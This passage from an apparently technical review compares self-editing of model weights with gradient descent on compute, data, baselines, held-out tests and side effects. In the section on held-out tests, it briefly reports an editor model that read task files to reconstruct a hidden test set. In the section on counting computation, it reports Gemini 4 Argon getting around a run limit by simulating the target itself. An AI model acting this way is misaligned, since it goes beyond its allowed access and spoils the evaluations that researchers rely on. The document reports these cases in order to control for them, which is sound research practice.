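*AutoScientists* (2026) measured such a slowdown. A team of agents improved nanochat from 0.998 to 0.9777 bits per byte in 50 experiments. Starting from that result, the team needed another 93 experiments to reach 0.9730, so the average gain per experiment fell to about an eighth of its earlier value. A single agent starting from the same point found no improvements in 100 experiments, mostly because it kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values. Organizing the search better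 therefore helped, but it did not restore the original pace.

SEAL's gains also became small after two rounds. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, the three models together answered 103 more of the problems after the first generation, 69 more after the second and 37 more after the third. Each generation solved about 100 problems that the previous one had failed, but the second failed 26 that the first had solved, and the third failed 66 that the second had solved. Some of this may be chance variation in the answers. If the rest is forgetting, the models were still learning at nearly the same rate, and progress slowed because they were forgetting more.

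## How to compare a self-edit with gradient descent

Few studies of self-editing run gradient descent on the same problem. Those that do often give the two methods different data or different amounts of computation, which makes their scores hard to compare. To judge whether self-editing learns faster, researchers have to define "faster", count all the resources each method uses, match the data and feedback, choose baselines, test on held-out problems, repeat the search, and check for damage to other abilities. Published results show what can go wrong at each step.

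For the looping fault in Qwen3.5-0.8B, whether editing or gradient descent was faster depends on whether speed is measured in time or in examples. GPT-6 Astra spent about 8 hours searching for its edit, while Syed's gradient training took 2 to 9 minutes on one processor, plus about an hour to generate practice answers. But Astra got its direction from eight short texts it had written itself, whereas Syed trained on at least 50 correct answers. Astra also tested its edits on many practice problems, however.

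The ranking also depends on how many tokens the edited model may use per answer, so a study that reports only one limit could find either method better. In Syed's comparison on MATH-500, Syed's gradient-trained edit of 1,398 weights scored 39.5% with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and Astra's edit scored 6.7%. Syed's edit stayed ahead at every limit up to 16,384 tokens, but at 32,768 Astra's was ahead, by 52.1% to 45.7%.

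### Counting the computation

By the rule of thumb from the first section, a forward pass takes two operations per weight for each token, and training takes six. The costs to compare are therefore

editing = 2 × editor size × editor tokens + 2 × target size × test tokens

training = 6 × target size × training tokens

Editor tokens include both the text the editor reads and the text it writes. When a model edits itself, the editor and the edited model are the same size, so a session takes as much computation as training on (editor tokens + test tokens) / 3 tokens.

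Takehi and colleagues allowed Astra 50 rounds of forward passes. If each round covers 64 problems and every answer runs to 32,768 tokens, the tests take

50 × 64 × 32,768 ≈ 105 million tokens

The same computation would train the model on about 35 million tokens. The real total must have been lower, because Astra used some rounds on short texts and the model's answers became shorter as the edits improved. In Syed's rerun with the final edit, the answers averaged about 22,000 tokens, and 50 full rounds at that length would take 70 million tokens.

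Syed's training used about 5.8 million tokens. Generating the practice answers took at most 46 million tokens of forward passes, for a total equivalent to about 21 million training tokens. Most of that was unnecessary, since a run on only 50 examples, with about 1.6 million training tokens, averaged 39.6% at the 4,096-token limit, compared with 42.9% for the full set.

These sums leave out Astra's own reasoning. If an editor has 1,000 times as many weights as its target, generating 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes as much computation as running the target on 100 million test tokens. When a company keeps its model's size secret, price is a rough substitute for computation. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas paid about $1 per run for Astra and $4 to $7 for three other editors.

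Counting only test runs can also miss some of the computation an editor uses. Skianis and Likas let each editor run the target model 50 times, but Gemini 4 Argon, a model from Google, wrote its own version of the target and ran that on an ordinary processor, which didn't count toward the limit.

### The cost of the 27-billion-weight sessions

Fan and colleagues used much shorter answers. In the eight sessions with a final check, the model could make 20 requests of at most 128 answers, each up to 4,096 tokens long. If it used every request for answers, the tests would take

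20 × 128 × 4,096 ≈ 10.5 million tokens

The opening diagnosis added at most 1 million tokens, and the final check at most 4.2 million. The editor could write up to 12,000 tokens in each of 160 turns, or 1.9 million in all. The total is about 17.6 million tokens, equivalent to training on 5.9 million.

The figure could be higher for two reasons. A request for hidden states could require processing up to 2.1 million tokens, four times as many as a request for answers. The computer also reloaded the editor's weights before every reply, so it may have had to reprocess the whole conversation each time. At up to 90,000 tokens per turn, this could add 14.4 million tokens and raise the equivalent to 10.7 million training tokens.

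Only two of the eight sessions produced a gain that was clearly more than luck. The expected number of sessions per success is one divided by the share of sessions that succeed. Here that is four sessions, or about 24 million training tokens by the lower estimate.

That is still a small amount of training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates each answer and then trains on it, which takes about eight operations per weight for each token. The computation for one session would be enough for about 1,100 answers of 4,096 tokens, whereas the training of 13 numbers described earlier used 90,000 (shorter) answers. Self-editing might therefore use less computation than reinforcement learning for the same gain. Nobody seems to have tested how much the 27-billion-weight model would learn from 1,100 answers.

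Another comparison is with gradient descent on the correct answers from the diagnosis that opens a session. In one session's diagnosis, about 50 of 256 answers finished within the limit, and about 48 of those were correct. Fifty correct answers were enough for Syed to repair the small model. The computation for one session would be enough for about 30 rounds of training on the 48 answers, even if each was 4,096 tokens long. If this training worked as well on the larger model as on the small one, there would be little reason to run the session.

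The number of operations alone doesn't determine how long a method takes or what equipment it needs. A model generates an answer one token at a time, while training processes all the tokens of a text together. In Syed's project, generation took at least three times as long per operation as training. But training needs more memory. The single graphics processor that Fan and colleagues used could not hold everything that ordinary Adam training stores for 27 billion weights, though LoRA would need much less.

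### The same data and the same feedback

Skianis and Likas gave the editors and the gradient methods the same 16 examples of simple tasks, such as naming a word's opposite, but the editors had prior knowledge of the tasks. In about half of the runs, the editors wrote extra examples, which covered up to 98% of the hidden test questions. Restricting Astra to the 16 examples lowered its average from 92.6% to 81.0%, below all four gradient methods (86.5% to 88.2%). When LoRA received the editors' extra examples, its average rose from 87.9% to 90.7%.

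The same mismatch affects the result most favorable to editing, the large lead over LoRA on a 7-billion-weight model. Much of that lead came from spelling tasks. On counting the letters in a word, the edited model scored 100% and LoRA 52.8%. The editor had worked out the answer from the spelling of every token in the vocabulary and written it into the weights, while LoRA had to learn the task from 16 examples. The editor's knowledge is an advantage to its user, but this result doesn't show that editing learns more from each example than LoRA does.

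Unequal feedback can also favor training. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) tested Qwen3.5-0.8B on two kinds of spatial puzzle. The first asks whether a landmark is ahead of, behind, left or right of an observer facing a given direction, and the second asks where one person stands relative to another after a series of clues. With Astra's published edit, the model solved 22.1% of the first kind and 33.7% of the second. With LoRA, it solved 100% and 98.8%. But the LoRA training used worked solutions to such puzzles, while Astra had made its edit to improve mathematics. Without the worked solutions in the training data, LoRA failed the preliminary test of whether it had learned the task.

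### Which baselines to run

Each baseline tests a simpler explanation for a gain. A decoding change, such as a higher temperature or turning thinking off, shows whether a user could have got the same result by changing a setting. Random search shows whether the model's choices mattered. A gradient-free method such as MeZO uses forward passes without any reasoning about weights. LoRA shows what gradients can do with a small set of added weights. Reinforcement learning on the same practice problems is the closest comparison, because it can use the same feedback the editor gets.

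The table shows which baselines researchers appear to have run for the three main examples of editing a language model.

| Baseline | Astra's edit of the 0.8B model | The 0.8B model's own edits | The 27B model's own edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding change | yes | yes | no |
| Random search | one random direction | one of the two versions | no |
| Gradient-free method | linear program | no | no |
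| LoRA | yes | no | no |
| Reinforcement learning | no | no | no |

The case that a model edited itself by reasoning is strongest for the largest model, but that model has none of these baselines. For the small model, Ling and colleagues ran random search only in the version with the smaller gains.

Other work replaces the language model with a conventional algorithm. *Tree-Ising* (2026) chooses the layers to edit with one forward scan, then optimizes the weight changes as a set of discrete choices. A closed-form solution to the same problem reached similar accuracy on practice problems but changed 62 times as many weights. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* also proposes a framework that uses only forward passes.

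A useful control for any edit is to shuffle its changes within each matrix, which keeps their values but scrambles their positions. Yang, Huang and colleagues did this twice with Astra's edit. With the shuffled versions, the model solved 1 and 3 of the 128 landmark puzzles, compared with an average of 28 with the real edit and none with no edit. So the gain depended on where the changes were made, not just on their size.

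The gradient descent baseline also has to be well tuned. The acknowledgments of *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* credit a colleague with pointing out that the PPO baselines for the video games were probably under-tuned. Better tuning might have narrowed Astra's lead in Breakout, although that lead was about twentyfold.

### Held-out tests, repeated searches and side effects

In one experiment, Skianis and Likas gave Gemini 4 Argon the test questions without their answers. The edited models scored 100% on those questions for all six tasks. On 30 questions that Gemini had not seen, they scored 6.7% on opposites, 16.7% on capital cities and 0% on translation into French. Gemini had answered the questions it was given from its own knowledge and stored each answer separately. But it found general rules for the arithmetic tasks, where the edited models also scored 100% on new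 numbers.

The editor also must not be able to read or reconstruct the held-out questions. In one of Skianis and Likas's runs, an editor with openly available weights read the task definitions on the computer and reconstructed the test set. They excluded that run and restricted file access in later ones.

Repeating the search shows how often it fails. Gemini finished one of six runs within a limit of 80 turns. That run scored 92.1%, but the average over all six was 32.5%, with the unfinished runs scored as Gemini had left them. Gradient training always finished, so dropping unfinished edits biases the comparison in favor of editing.

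An edit can succeed at its task and still ruin the model. One of Gemini's edits taught a model to add 7 to any number and scored 100%, but it raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 17.3 to 752,686, so the model could no longer predict language. Small edits were safer. None of the 44 edits that changed fewer than 100,000 weights raised perplexity by more than 5%, but 5 of the 14 that changed more than 10 million did. Some failures don't show up in perplexity, though. When Skianis and Likas rephrased the prompts as questions and answers, the accuracy of one editor's models fell to 13%, compared with 48% for a small gradient update.

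Gradient training can also seriously damage a model's existing abilities. Yang, Huang and colleagues checked whether their models could still tell which of two points was closer to a third. With Astra's edit, the model scored 94% and 92% on two versions of this task. After LoRA training on the spatial puzzles, it scored between 0 and 2%, because it applied the steps it had learned for the puzzles to the distance questions. This is good evidence that a small edit can preserve abilities that training destroys, though mixing distance questions into the training data might have prevented the loss.

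### A classifier written from its data

Garrido Merchán tested whether a language model can replace the whole training process. For each small dataset, Claude Opus 5 received every training row and the shape of a small network, and had to write all the network's weights. It could not run code or test the network. Most of the datasets came from formulas invented for the study, so Claude could not have memorized them. Garrido Merchán also trained the same networks with Adam from 20 random starts, and fitted other standard methods such as decision trees.

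In one problem, the points form four clusters at the corners of a tilted square, and opposite corners belong to the same class. If p and q are a point's coordinates along the directions of the square's sides, measured from the center, the class depends on whether p and q have the same sign. Claude used the quantity

|p + q| − |p − q|

which is positive if the signs match and negative if they differ. For p = 2 and q = 3 it is 5 − 1 = 4, and for p = 2 and q = −3 it is 1 − 5 = −4. Since |a| equals relu(a) + relu(−a), a network can compute this with four units. Claude's network classified all 120 new points correctly, while the network trained with Adam reached 96.6%.

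The table gives results on six of the problems, including results from another language model, Grok 4.7. The first three scores are accuracies. The others are the share of the variation in the outcome that the network explains, where 1 is perfect. Each language model's score comes from the better of the two networks it wrote.

| Problem | Claude Opus 5 | Grok 4.7 | Best fitted method |
|---|---|---|---|
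| Opposite corners of a square | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.992 |
| A core inside a shell | 0.992 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Two spiral arms | 0.617 | 0.742 | 0.992 |
| A surface with three folds | 0.508 | 0.845 | 0.859 |
| A sine wave | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| Strength of concrete | 0.744 | 0.741 | 0.875 |

Claude missed the folds because it looked at one input at a time, and the folds ran at an angle to both inputs. Grok found them from the same rows, so the task was possible. A third model, Claude Sonnet 5, returned nothing on three of the twelve problems after using half a million tokens on each.

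The study did not fully isolate Claude Opus 5 from the answers. Claude wrote its networks in the same session that had created the hidden formulas, and Garrido Merchán relied on it not to look them up. But Grok had no access to any files and did slightly better on average, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the main result.

The comparison with Adam covers accuracy but not computation. The network for the four clusters has 42 weights. Suppose each training run goes over the 120 rows 1,000 times, using about 6 operations per weight for each row. Twenty runs then take 20 × 6 × 42 × 120 × 1,000, or about 600 million operations. A language model with only a billion weights uses about 2 billion operations to write one token. Writing the weights by reasoning therefore took far more computation than training them, although it needed no more data.

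### Facts stored outside the network

Kim reports the largest measured speed advantage over fine-tuning, but the method does not change the trained network. For each new fact, an added layer stores the tokens that name the subject, the hidden state at the point where the answer should begin, and the answer. Storing a fact takes one forward pass, or about 12 milliseconds. The layer supplies the answer only if the subject appears word for word in the last 64 tokens and the current hidden state closely matches the stored one. It does this by raising the score of each answer token just above that of every other token.

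Kim added 10,000 facts this way in about two minutes. The model then answered 99.9% of the questions about them and 97.4% of the rephrased versions, and 98.2% of its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. Its perplexity changed by 0.003%. As the first section described, fine-tuning and LoRA badly damaged the model, and it forgot most of the facts.

This works much like a database lookup. The layer would not trigger on a question that uses a different name for the subject, or on one that needs the fact only as an intermediate step. Kim also tried writing facts into the model's own tables of word statistics, but this failed because different questions tend to end in the same few words and so lead to the same entries.

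A fairer baseline than fine-tuning would be a program that searches the stored sentences and puts the relevant one in the prompt. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* made a similar comparison, in which facts that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote into a transformer's weights gave worse results than a plain keyword search over the original sentences.

### Four kinds of gain

An edit may improve a model by repairing a fault, adding a fact, compiling a known procedure into weights, or giving it a new skill. Evidence that self-editing is faster than gradient descent for one of these is only weak evidence that it is faster for the others.

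Most of the successful edits to language models were repairs, and no one has measured a speed advantage for them. On the small Qwen model, gradient descent stopped the loops in less time than Astra did, and probably with less computation. For the 27-billion-weight model and its damaged copy, there is no repair made by gradient descent to compare with.

Kim found that adding each fact took much less time than with fine-tuning, but the facts were stored outside the weights, and the fine-tuning did not rehearse old material. The hypernetworks described earlier also add information in a fraction of a second, but only after long training.

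The clearest advantage of writing weights directly is that compiling a known procedure takes less experience than learning it through training. As described earlier, Astra's Breakout network and most of the networks that Claude wrote for Kundu beat trained ones without any practice. But neither study compared total computation, and in both the language model already knew how to solve the task.

Learning a new skill is the hardest case, and nobody has shown that editing does it faster than gradient descent. Garrido Merchán's experiment comes closest, since Claude had to infer each rule from data, but the networks were tiny and the method took more computation than training. Yang, Huang and colleagues tried five times, without gradients, to improve on Astra's published edit for the spatial puzzles. In one attempt, Astra received 72 practice puzzles and full access to the weights. With its new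 edit, the edited model solved 31 of the 128 landmark puzzles and 65 of the 200 clue puzzles, slightly fewer than the 34 and 69 it solved with the old edit in a matching run.

The model trained with LoRA learned to solve the puzzles, but the skill was narrow. It still solved 82% of the puzzles when the clues used unfamiliar sentence patterns, but when trained only on the five easier levels, it solved 42% of the puzzles on the five harder levels.
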